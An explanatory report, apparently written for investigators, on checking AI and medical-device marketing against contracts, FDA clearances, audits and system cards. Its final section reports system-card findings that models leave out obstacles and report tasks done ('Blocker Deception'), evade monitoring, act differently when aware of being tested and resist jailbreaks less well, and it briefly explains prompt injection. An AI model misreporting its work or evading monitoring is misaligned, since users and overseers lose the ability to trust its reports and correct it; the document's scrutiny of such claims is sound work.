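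| Permitted use | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and scope of the particular contract |
| Supply chain | The contractor answers for any AI provider | Separate terms for the model's developer, its host, the company that adapts it and the company that delivers the finished product |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must make the most use they can of US-controlled models |
| Trade secrets | No express protection | No duty to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |

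The separate terms for each role would have helped with the Microsoft deck because an investigator could have seen which company was responsible for a limit. Microsoft could have been both the host and the company delivering the product, with OpenAI as the developer, each with written duties to the government. The GSA took comments on the revision until early August.

The first draft also gave agencies useful rights to information. They could request system cards, testing methods, known limitations and performance figures, and run their own automated tests on the product at any time. The contractor had to report within seven days any change that materially weakened the safeguards. An agency could therefore compare a sales deck with the system card and test any claim on which they differed. The public would benefit less, because the draft barred the government from disclosing a contractor's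 confidential documents unless a law required it, and classed the government's tests as government data.

Without waiting for the GSA, a buyer can specify the applicable usage policy and model version in the contract, attach the sales claims it relied on, and require the supplier to repeat its tests when the model changes. A military buyer's most useful demand is an operational test, in which ordinary soldiers use the product under realistic conditions rather than watching the company's engineers demonstrate it.

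### Performance claims and military tests

The Pentagon has said little about how it tests language models. After the July 2025 awards, it would not tell reporters whether it had vetted the four developers' models beforehand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An official instead cited "risk management practices". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, called this a missed opportunity to explain the testing. Khlaaf noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing, and said the contracts had been awarded too quickly for proper assessments.

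An Anthropic official answered the same reporter with a sales claim that Claude models were "the least likely to hallucinate" on the market, and cited a leaderboard called MASK. MASK tests honesty, meaning whether a model will contradict what it otherwise states to be true when someone pressures it to lie. An honest model can still get facts wrong, so "hallucinate" was the wrong term for what MASK measures. The claim is compatible with Anthropic's later statement that AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, since the most accurate model on the market could still make too many errors for that use.

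Pentagon officials make performance claims too. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said in September 2026 that troops using Maven, Palantir's battlefield software, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported no test figures to support these comparisons. Michael was also defending the removal of Anthropic's models, which he said was about 90% complete. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. A developer's productivity figures for its commercial product may therefore be of little use to a military buyer.

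Governments have been checking claims about weapons for longer than claims about AI. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Raytheon factory that Patriot missiles, which can fire automatically, had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles they had engaged. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. By April 1992 the Army claimed success in more than 70% of engagements in Saudi Arabia and more than 40% in Israel. In September 1992 Congress's auditors reported that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest kind of evidence that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead.

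The true success rate could have been well above 9%, because nobody had collected good data on most engagements. Raytheon disputed the work of the missile's best-known critic, Theodore Postol of MIT, who had studied television footage of the intercepts. The company argued that the cameras were too slow to show what had happened. Even if Raytheon was right about the footage, 41 crossed paths would not be proof that 41 warheads had been destroyed.

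In a more recent case, involving software, the Army awarded the weapons company Anduril about $100 million in July 2025 to lead a team, including Palantir, that would build a prototype network linking soldiers, sensors and commanders. In an internal memo that September, the Army's chief technology officer rated an early version "very high risk". The Army could not control who saw which data, track what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that needed assessment.

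Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". That could be accurate, since the team may have fixed the problems by the time the memo became public in October, but an outsider would need the results of a later review of the same applications to check. Palantir said the Army had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. That could also be accurate, since the flaws could have been in other companies' applications. The Army's chief information officer said the process had helped the Army find and reduce the risks.

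Anduril also markets software called Lattice as a way for a few people to control many autonomous machines. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen drone boats using Lattice had failed during a Navy exercise off California that May. The newspaper also reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that such failures are normal when a company develops weapons quickly and tests them often, and that they did not point to fundamental flaws.

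That is a good answer for the boats, because exercises are meant to find faults before equipment is used in war. It's less convincing for Altius, which soldiers were already using in combat, though Russian jamming may have caused failures that would not occur elsewhere. A buyer would need to know how many drones Ukraine launched, how many hit their targets and how heavy the jamming was, and compare those figures with what Anduril had promised for the same conditions.

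### What secrecy keeps from outsiders

Nobody outside the government and its contractors can run tests on a classified network. A journalist who finds that the public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for an air strike can't conclude that the military version would refuse too, because it may have different instructions, filters or training. Outsiders also can't see the logs of what soldiers asked, how often the safety controls intervened, or whether someone overrode them.

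Some of the missing information is less sensitive. In her letter, Warren asked for the full terms of all eight agreements, any guardrails on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the tests used to compare models, and the process for checking targets that AI suggests. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. She requested answers by 20 July, unclassified where possible.

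The Pentagon's published evidence of success measured how much its AI platform was used. More than 1.3 million Pentagon employees had used it in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. These figures show that the platform is popular, but people could use a model that gave wrong answers just as much, and might use it even more if they had to repeat their questions.

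Members of Congress on the relevant committees, government auditors and the Pentagon's inspector general can see classified records, so they could compare a contract with the developer's public promises when journalists can't. They could also publish an unclassified finding on whether the two match, without revealing any mission.

Developers may not know how the military uses their models. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in a US air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. OpenAI says its cloud controls and security-cleared staff would let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. If those employees saw a violation on a classified network, they could report it inside the company and the government, but telling the public would generally be illegal.

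## Medical device promotion

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a description of what it has allowed each medical device to do, which anyone can compare with the manufacturer's website. Outsiders can see much less of what AI developers agree with the military. A device manufacturer also generally needs the FDA's permission to change what its product is for, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its usage policy at any time. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices on 15 October 2026, or about 1,195 after merging repeated clearances of the same device.

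### What a clearance covers

A device's intended use is the purpose for which a regulator clears or certifies it. Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the FDA reviews each device for specific "indications for use". These usually name the condition and the patients. The manufacturer normally writes the public summary of its application, so the summary is a safety claim that a regulator has had the chance to challenge.

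FDA clearance has a lower standard than approval, which the agency reserves mainly for the riskiest devices. US rules treat any suggestion by a company that clearance amounts to official approval as misleading. If a website calls a cleared device "FDA-approved", that phrase alone is a mismatch between the marketing and the device's regulatory status.

Suppose the FDA clears a program that helps radiologists measure lung nodules they have already found on adults' CT scans. Its maker could go beyond the clearance in several ways:

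| Invented advertisement | What goes beyond the clearance |
|---|---|
| "Finds the nodules your radiologists miss" | The function, because the FDA cleared the program only to measure nodules |
| "For patients of every age" | The patients, because the clearance covers only adults |
| "Results without waiting for a radiologist" | The user, because the clearance assumes a radiologist |

A doctor may still use the program on a child. *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (2024) explains that US law allows this "off-label" use, which accounts for up to a fifth of prescriptions, but bans companies from promoting it. Off-label promotion can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act if the government pays for the product. Companies have some protection for truthful speech, but not for false claims. In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out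 the conviction of a drug salesman, Alfred Caronia, reasoning that the First Amendment limits the government's power to punish truthful promotion of a lawful use.

Comparing a device's marketing with its FDA clearance works best when the clearance is specific. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* notes that many imaging devices enter the US market with very general indications. If the FDA clears software to "process and display medical images" and a brochure promotes it for spotting strokes, an investigator may need a specialist to judge whether that is a new intended use or an example of the cleared one.

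European law addresses misleading promotion more directly. Du and Zhang (2026), in *AI-assisted IVF company websites*, cite Article 7 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which prohibits advertising that misleads or doesn't match a device's intended purpose. A company can also violate the article by failing to mention a likely risk.

But outsiders have less to compare in Europe. Manufacturers must supply clinical evidence to get the CE certificate that allows them to sell in the EU, but this evidence is not public (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in radiology*). Even the statements of intended use can be confusing. *How AI should be used in radiology* examined 139 of them and found 56 with disclaimers, 13 of which appeared to contradict the product's claim. Some products claimed to help diagnose, prioritize or assess the risk of a condition, then added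 "not for diagnostic use". An investigator who compares a brochure with only part of such a statement could miss a mismatch or report a false one.

### Wellness products and warning letters

Wellness products, such as an app that encourages people to walk more, are exempt from medical device regulation if they are low-risk and unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Some software that advises doctors is also exempt, provided the doctors can check the reasons for its advice themselves. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?* warns that sales claims implying a clinical or predictive function can turn a wellness product into a medical device, which changes the rules it has to meet.

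Exer Labs, a Denver company, had listed its Exer Scan app with the FDA as equipment for measuring exercise, a category exempt from 510(k) review. But the company's website offered to "screen and treat Parkinson's, TB, Cerebral Palsy and more" (quoted in Citeline's *AI-Based Screening Tool For Musculoskeletal Issues Gets US FDA Warning Letter*). The FDA inspected the company in October 2024 and sent it a warning letter in February 2025 (FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025)).

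Citeline reported that the claims went beyond the app's 510(k) clearance, but Hogan Lovells' *Complying with FDA GMP rules for AI-enabled diagnostic devices* says the app was exempt and had no such clearance. The difference matters to anyone searching the FDA's databases, because a company can list an exempt product without the agency reviewing how well it works.

SeniorLife Technologies, in Washington State, promoted its SeniorLife.AI app as "Proven to reduce falls by 58%" and able to "Detect early signs of Alzheimer's". The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the company's website and app store listings also falsely claimed FDA approval. The FDA inspected the company in March 2025 and sent it a warning letter on 21 August (FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025)). An investigator could have caught the false approval claim by searching the FDA's public databases, but would need the company's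 data to check the 58% figure.

The case of Whoop, which makes a fitness wristband, is more debatable. The company presented its estimates of users' blood pressure as wellness information, but in July 2025 the FDA warned it that measuring blood pressure is closely tied to diagnosing high blood pressure. Whoop publicly responded that the agency was exceeding its authority. Mintz's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* (2025) concludes that a product's features can establish its intended use even if the company calls it a wellness product.

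The FDA then moved partway toward Whoop's position. FDA Law Update (2026) reported that on 6 January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors. The wellness guidance can now cover some non-invasive wearables that estimate blood pressure, as long as the company does not promote them for diagnosing or managing disease. An investigator comparing a 2025 advertisement with the 2026 guidance could therefore mistake a change in the rules for a change in the company's behaviour.

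Warning letters state the FDA's allegations and ask the company to respond; they are not court findings. They are also a poor measure of how common misleading promotion is. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026), published in August, reports that two of the FDA offices that oversee devices posted no warning letters about device advertising in the period it covered. This could be because companies behaved well or because the offices focused on other matters.

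### An audit of 119 devices

The earliest published audit to compare AI devices' marketing systematically with their clearances appears to be the one by Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers, from New York University and its hospital system, went through 510(k) clearances from November 2021 to March 2022 by hand because the FDA's website had no keyword search for the summaries. They screened 3,500 devices, sought the summaries of the 1,100 that had one available, and kept 119 with substantial software similar to that of devices on the FDA's AI list. They then compared each summary with the company's public marketing:

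| Category | FDA summary | Marketing | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherent, with AI | Mentions AI, machine learning or a proprietary diagnostic algorithm | Agrees with the summary | 44 |
| Adherent, without AI | Mentions none of these | Mentions none of these | 52 |
| Contentious | No mention of AI, and the device is not on the FDA's AI list | Hints at AI with words such as "smart" | 8 |
| Discrepant | No mention of AI, and the device is not on the FDA's AI list | Claims AI or uses terms such as "machine learning" | 15 |

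In total, 96 devices (80.7%) were adherent. Clark and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score that gives each contentious device half a point:

(96 + 0.5 × 8) / 119 = 84.0%

The half point is a convention, and readers can use a range instead. Between 15 and 23 of the 119 devices (13% to 19%) had a mismatch, depending on whether the contentious ones count. For the 15 discrepant devices alone, the 95% interval is about 8% to 20%. This interval accounts only for chance, not for any bias in how the researchers chose the devices.

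The choice of denominator matters more. Marketing for the 52 adherent devices without AI made no AI claim that could be wrong, so including them makes the industry look more consistent. Of the other 67 devices, whose marketing mentioned or suggested AI or a diagnostic algorithm, 15 (22%) were discrepant. A hospital manager reading an advertisement for an AI device would care more about the 22% than the 13%.

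One of the discrepant devices was NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain. Its FDA summary mentioned an algorithm but not AI, and described a system for "measuring and displaying" the speed of blood flow and the presence of emboli (clots or bubbles in the blood). The advertisement described "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics" and said the device captured data "to identify brain illnesses and diseases".

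The second part of that advertisement may be the more serious problem, because identifying a disease is a bigger medical claim than displaying blood flow. The company could answer that doctors have always used ultrasound to help diagnose patients, and that the advertisement promised only to "guide" their diagnosis. Clark and colleagues categorized devices only by whether the marketing and the summary agree about AI, so their categories don't show whether the two agree about the device's medical purpose.

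The audit therefore did not test whether any device was safe or accurate, and Clark and colleagues said they were not suggesting that developers sold unsafe products. A device with an honest AI label and a badly misstated error rate could still count as adherent. The researchers also struggled to find marketing for some devices, because many companies required buyers to request a demonstration or consultation first. If salespeople made bolder claims in those meetings than the companies made on their public websites, the audit would have missed them.

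The coding rules also list "predictive analytics" as an example term for both the contentious and the discrepant categories, so two coders could classify the same advertisement differently. The paper reports no measure of agreement between coders.

Two of the audit's statistics could also mislead readers. The text gives radiology's share of the sample as 82.35%, but the correct figure is 63% (75 of 119), as the paper's table shows. *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech*, a report in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, repeated the wrong figure. Clark and colleagues also reported a statistically significant result for radiology and cardiovascular devices, but about 83% of the devices in each group were adherent, so the audit provides no evidence that one specialty exaggerates more than the other.

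### Why a summary might not mention AI

If a device is advertised as using AI but its clearance summary does not mention any, the device may contain no AI, in which case the advertisement is AI washing in the narrow sense. The manufacturer may also have left the AI out of the summary or added it after clearance. If the AI was added after clearance, the investigator should ask whether the change was big enough to need a new clearance.

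The FDA's list can't show which explanation is right. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways* notes that the agency compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications, updates it irregularly, and sometimes adds devices long after clearing them. A device whose summary doesn't mention AI will probably be missing from the list too, so Clark and colleagues' two checks largely overlapped.

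Yindalon Aphinyanaphongs, one of the authors, told AuntMinnie that marketing writers might be out of touch with the technical staff who deal with the FDA. He also suggested that companies might claim AI as a tactic for raising money. Clark and colleagues add that manufacturers had no standard format for describing software and had to rely on FDA guidance from 2005.

Commentators from Stanford, quoted in RAPS's *Some devices claim AI/ML capabilities*, warned that developers might learn there is no penalty for misleading marketing, because "it is difficult for the FDA to effectively police product marketing".

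No published study appears to have repeated the audit on newer devices, although the list has grown a great deal since 2022. A 2025 review, *FDA-Approved AI Solutions in Dental Imaging*, found one similar case while searching for products to include. A manufacturer's website described OraQ AI, a program that supports dentists' decisions, as FDA-approved, but the review found no public record of a clearance. The review was not an audit of marketing, so this case doesn't show how often such claims occur. The review's title also uses "FDA-approved" for products that the FDA had cleared.

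### What the public record leaves out

An FDA summary is more useful for checking what a device is for than how well it works. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. These are the shares that reported each kind of information:

| Information | Share of 691 summaries |
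|---|---|
| Study design | 53% |
| Number of patients or samples studied | 47% |
| Sensitivity, the share of real cases the device detects | 24% |
| Specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears | 22% |
| Accuracy | 5% |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 4.5% |

If a brochure advertises 95% accuracy, an investigator will usually find no accuracy figure in the summary to compare it with, so the pair would count as missing evidence. The manufacturer may have given the FDA more information in its confidential application, but a hospital choosing between products can't see it.

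Lin and colleagues found that summaries had improved in some ways. Among devices cleared since 2021, 19% had an assessment of bias, for example by sex or age, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. But only 13% had reported safety assessment results, down from 37%. Newer devices had fewer reports of harm or malfunction, though they had been on the market for less time.

Published research can fill some of the gaps. Antonissen and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers on 173 AI products for radiology that had CE certificates in March 2023. They found at least one for 66% of the products, up from 36% of the 100 products in a similar review in 2020. The share was higher, at 81%, among the 85 older products that appeared in both reviews.

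Antonissen and colleagues also sorted the papers by what they measured, using a six-level scale that an investigator can apply to sales claims. Level 2 studies measure how accurately the software detects disease on its own. Level 3 studies measure whether it improves a radiologist's diagnosis, level 4 whether it changes treatment, level 5 whether patients do better, and level 6 the costs to society. A level 2 study could support the claim "detects 90% of fractures", but a company that advertises "better outcomes for patients" needs a level 5 study.

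Only 31% of the products had any evidence at level 3 or above. Of the 421 papers that were new since the 2020 review, 45% were independent of the company selling the product. Company funding doesn't make a result wrong, but a buyer should want at least one independent study. The review can't show how many companies exaggerated, because it measured the evidence and not the marketing. The number of papers on a product doesn't show whether the company's claims about it are accurate.

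In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for stronger evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices and published papers from those trials for 12. They found only three devices that had been tested on outcomes such as deaths, serious illness or return to hospital. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

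The method does not support a title this strong. The researchers identified trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, some of which they could not open in full, and did not systematically search for unregistered studies. A trial that began after clearance could easily be missing from the summary. Antonissen and colleagues cite two large studies of AI in breast cancer screening, MASAI and PRAIM, as recent high-level evidence, and a search that relies on FDA links could miss studies like these. The abstract also calls all 34 trials prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the data, but the paper's table classifies four as retrospective.

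Even if the true number of devices with evidence on patient outcomes were ten times higher, it would be about 2% of the total. An investigator who reads in a brochure that a device "saves lives" should ask for the trial, because the device's clearance almost certainly didn't depend on one.

### Fertility companies' websites

Du and Zhang, of the University of Macau, studied the websites of 21 companies that sell AI for in vitro fertilization (IVF). The companies offered 30 tools, most of which help clinics choose embryos, eggs or sperm. The researchers saved the websites in August 2023, and one researcher answered 22 questions about each site. A second coder repeated the work on about 60% of the sample, and agreement between the two coders (kappa) was at least 0.83 on every question.

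| What the website did | Companies out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Mentioned benefits of AI | 21 |
| Claimed greater accuracy | 13 |
| Claimed to raise IVF success rates | 5 |
| Cited published studies as validation | 15 |
| Gave the size of the dataset behind the AI | 7 |
| Explicitly described risks of using AI | 0 |
| Had a privacy policy covering patients' health data in the AI product | 0 |

Some accuracy claims are hard to interpret. One company advertised an embryo tool as "38% more accurate than embryologist alone". If an embryologist is right half the time, this could mean the AI is right 69% of the time (50% × 1.38) or 88% of the time (50% + 38 percentage points). Another company, which sells sperm tests directly to consumers, claimed "97% accuracy with less than a 20% error margin". That might mean 97% of its measurements were within 20% of a laboratory's, but a customer could easily think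 it means 97% of the results are correct.

Accurate predictions also don't necessarily raise success rates. A program may predict very well which embryos will lead to a pregnancy, but it can't improve the embryos, so it can't help a patient who has no viable ones become pregnant. A claim to "increase IVF success rates by an average of 15%" therefore needs a trial that compares pregnancies or births with and without the AI.

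Du and Zhang describe such claims as false advertising and say there is no established evidence that AI improves IVF results. They point out that the UK's fertility regulator gives a "black" rating to incubators that automatically analyse embryos, because it found no effect on the outcome of treatment. However, of the two papers they cite for the results of randomized trials, one is only the plan for a trial, and the other appeared in 2024, after they had saved the websites. Most of these claims are better described as unsupported than as false, but a company that makes them without good evidence could still be breaking advertising law.

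Du and Zhang may also have read one claim too harshly. They list "detects 93% of large follicles compared to highly skilled professionals" as a company's claim that its AI outperforms experts. The sentence more likely means that the AI found 93% of the follicles that experts found, which would make it slightly worse than the experts.

The websites' failure to mention risks is harder to excuse. An embryo tool could give a viable embryo a low score, and the clinic might then discard it. The sites marketed to consumers as well as clinics, and two companies sold products that patients could use with no clinical oversight. If the sites were aimed only at clinics, companies could reasonably argue that warnings belong in the instructions for professionals, since 28 of the 30 tools require a doctor's supervision or final decision.

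Du and Zhang replaced the companies' names with codes, which limits how far others can follow up the study. They also compared the websites with general scientific evidence rather than with each product's certificate, so they can't say whether a company promoted a use beyond its intended purpose. The versions of the websites they studied were three years old when the study appeared in September 2026. Some companies may have corrected their sites since then, and two sites were no longer accessible when the researchers checked again in June 2026.

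### Selling dental AI to dentists

*Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Moezzi and Hofmann, 2026) examined marketing material that four companies aimed at dentists in September and October 2025. The companies sell software that marks possible decay and other problems on X-rays. Their marketing often stressed "case acceptance", meaning how many patients agree to the treatment a dentist recommends. The FDA doesn't review case acceptance.

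Pearl AI advertised increases in patients' acceptance of treatment of 37% for deep cleaning, 34% for crowns and 19% for fillings. It also said its pictures made it "harder for patients to question" a treatment plan. Overjet promised "25% higher care acceptance" and an average return of 18 times the investment, and repeatedly mentioned its FDA clearance. VideaHealth offered to "unlock hidden revenue" in a practice's existing X-rays. Diagnocat put more emphasis on efficiency and lower costs.

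A clearance can show that the FDA accepted the software for finding decay, but it doesn't support a claim about revenue. A dentist who sees both on one page may give the financial claim more credit than it deserves. To check a figure like 34%, an investigator would need to know how many practices the company studied, for how long, and whether those practices changed anything else at the same time.

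A higher acceptance rate can be good or bad for patients. Patients benefit if clearer pictures persuade them to treat real decay before it gets worse, but if the software marks harmless spots and patients can't easily question them, some will pay for crowns they don't need. The acceptance rate would rise either way, so a useful study would have independent dentists judge whether the extra treatment was necessary. Moezzi and Hofmann accept that AI can help persuade reluctant patients to have appropriate care, and the companies argue that their pictures improve trust and understanding. Diagnocat also tells dentists that the clinician makes the final decision.

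Moezzi and Hofmann chose the four companies for their prominence and selected items that mentioned subjects such as revenue, efficiency, patient communication or clinical decisions. The sample therefore can't show how much of the companies' marketing is about money. The researchers also excluded purely technical material, so their finding that no company discussed overtreatment or the weaknesses of AI may not hold for user manuals. They did not test agreement between coders, because they were interpreting the material rather than counting it. The quotations are still good evidence that the companies made these claims.

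### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is something the AI made up. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company. According to the announcement, at least four major Texas hospitals were using the product, and an investigation had found that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals.

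The settlement itself, called an assurance of voluntary compliance, is milder. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it imposed no financial penalty and that Pieces denied breaking the law or misstating its hallucination rate. Pieces agreed to explain its performance figures more clearly and to tell customers how the product could cause harm. The company complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the agreement's "sole focus" was the hallucination rate, and that it would last five years but the state could end it after one.

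The settlement doesn't establish whether the rate was accurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to change how it describes its figures, and the attorney general's announcement did not give a corrected rate. Journalists should therefore quote the settlement separately from the press release.

By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries checked against patients' records, with no severe errors found, to support its advertised rate. That is about one in 18 of the 5.4 million summaries it had recently announced. If the company had checked 10,000 and found no severe errors, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 3,300, about 30 times the advertised rate.

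The advertised rate also depends on which hallucinations count as severe. Suppose the AI writes that a patient has no allergies when the record lists a penicillin allergy. One reviewer might call that severe because a doctor could prescribe penicillin, while another might call it moderate because the hospital's prescribing system would probably raise an alert. Pieces said it was developing its own system for classifying hallucinations by risk because the industry had none. That work is useful, but a company that both defines "severe" and counts the cases can lower its rate by narrowing the definition.

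Even if the claimed rate of one severe error per 100,000 summaries was accurate, 5.4 million summaries would contain about 54 severe errors. A hospital that doubts the rate could check a random sample of its own summaries, using its own definition of "severe".

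## AI product launches

When an AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes an announcement, a table of test scores, a customer page and a system card at about the same time. It sells the model under terms of service it wrote earlier. Anyone can collect these documents without a records request or a sales meeting, but they change after launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 opens with a list of corrections dated 11 June, two days after the first version. Several charts had the wrong model name, and one test was listed with the wrong effort setting, which controls how long the model works on a problem. An investigator should save all the documents on launch day and check for changes a week or two later.

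### Matching the scores to the product

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations have to apply for it.

When customers use Fable, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's customer page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Because three models can answer under one product name, an investigator needs the system card for each. On the same page, Anthropic recommends a fourth model, Opus 5.5, for most everyday work.

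The customer page has a table of 14 tests, and the scores in the Fable 5.2 column do not all belong to Fable:

| Test | Score | Version tested | What a buyer should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | Fable 5.2 at "Xhigh" effort | Whether they will use that setting. The rival Gemini 4 Carbon's 41.1% is for medium effort |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6% | Fable 5.2 | Little, since Mythos scored only 0.7 points more |
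| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | Mythos 5.2 | Whether they qualify for Mythos. Each developer's score also comes from different tasks |
| De novo binder design (proteins) | 85.1% | Mythos 5.2 | Whether Fable would pass their questions to Opus 5 |
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | 64.9% | Fable 5.2 | Whether anyone else has repeated the test, which Anthropic ran itself |

Anthropic labels the Mythos scores, so a careful reader won't be misled. It also includes results that don't favour Fable, such as a test of business workflows on which Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 51.4%. But the table compares Fable with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which stopped being OpenAI's newest model when GPT-6.2 Astra came out later in November.

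Anthropic began showing the performance lost to its safeguards only after customers had noticed the loss. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that when Fable 5 returned to customers in July after a suspension, many users thought it had become less capable. Outside testers found that the model was unchanged but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one table, with a footnote on the difference between them. The cybersecurity safeguards had lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

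Customers got less help with earlier launches. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When o3 went on sale in April 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured its score at about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI had not hidden the difference, because its original chart had shown a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing power, but most press coverage gave only the higher figure.

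In the same month, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" that it did not release. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in small print and said it often tries out custom variants. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a custom version.

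### An audit of two November launches

The audit below applies the earlier coding rules to Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The sales claims come from Anthropic's customer page and the headline and opening of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, because buyers are likely to read these first. The safety claims are findings from the two system cards, mostly as quoted or summarized in Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed reviews. A "jailbreak" is a request worded to make a model do something it would normally refuse.

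| Product and property | Sales claim | Safety claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, long tasks | Works for days, and is best for research and other fields "where judgment and accuracy matter most" | "Subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise | Omission of a known limit |
| Fable 5.2, hostile instructions | "Robust safeguards" that send flagged questions to weaker models | Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards | Consistent on how the safeguards work |
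| Fable 5.2, supervision | "Keeps itself honest on long runs" | Awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts | Missing evidence |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, long tasks | "Better results on demanding tasks" | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work | Omission of a known limit |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, hostile instructions | None in the opening | Resistance to jailbreaks got worse, so OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses | No pair |
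| GPT-6.2 Astra, supervision | None in the opening | Better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests | No pair |

**Long tasks.** Anthropic's finding about judgment comes from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, and most participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without it. But the model cited only loosely relevant papers and overestimated how new its ideas were. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

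Both claims can be true, since a model can save weeks of work and still misjudge which ideas are worth pursuing. The omission matters because Anthropic advertises Fable for scientific research, and a laboratory that relied on the customer page could spend months on an idea somebody had already published. The severity is therefore medium. Anthropic could reply that it found the weakness in Mythos on specialized problems, and that Fable may do better in physics or finance. Test results from those fields would show whether it does.

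OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception" on the model telling users that a task is done when something stopped it from finishing. For example, a company might ask it to move 50,000 customer records to a new system. One file will not open, so the model moves the rest and reports that the job is done. On a task that takes hours, the final report may be all that anybody reads, so an omission there can be worse than an obvious failure.

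*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the finding among the card's highlights, which give no rate. An increase from 1% to 2% would matter much less than one from 10% to 20%, so a buyer should look up the figures before deciding how closely to check the model's reports. The announcement has a section on safety and alignment further down the page, where a warning would reduce the mismatch only for people who read that far.

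**Hostile instructions** can come from the user, as in a jailbreak, or from an outsider, as in a prompt injection attack. The outsider hides instructions in a web page or email, and the model follows them while working for its user. Anthropic's phrase "robust safeguards" refers to protections against users who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A company that wants Fable to read its email also needs to know about prompt injection, which the customer page does not mention.

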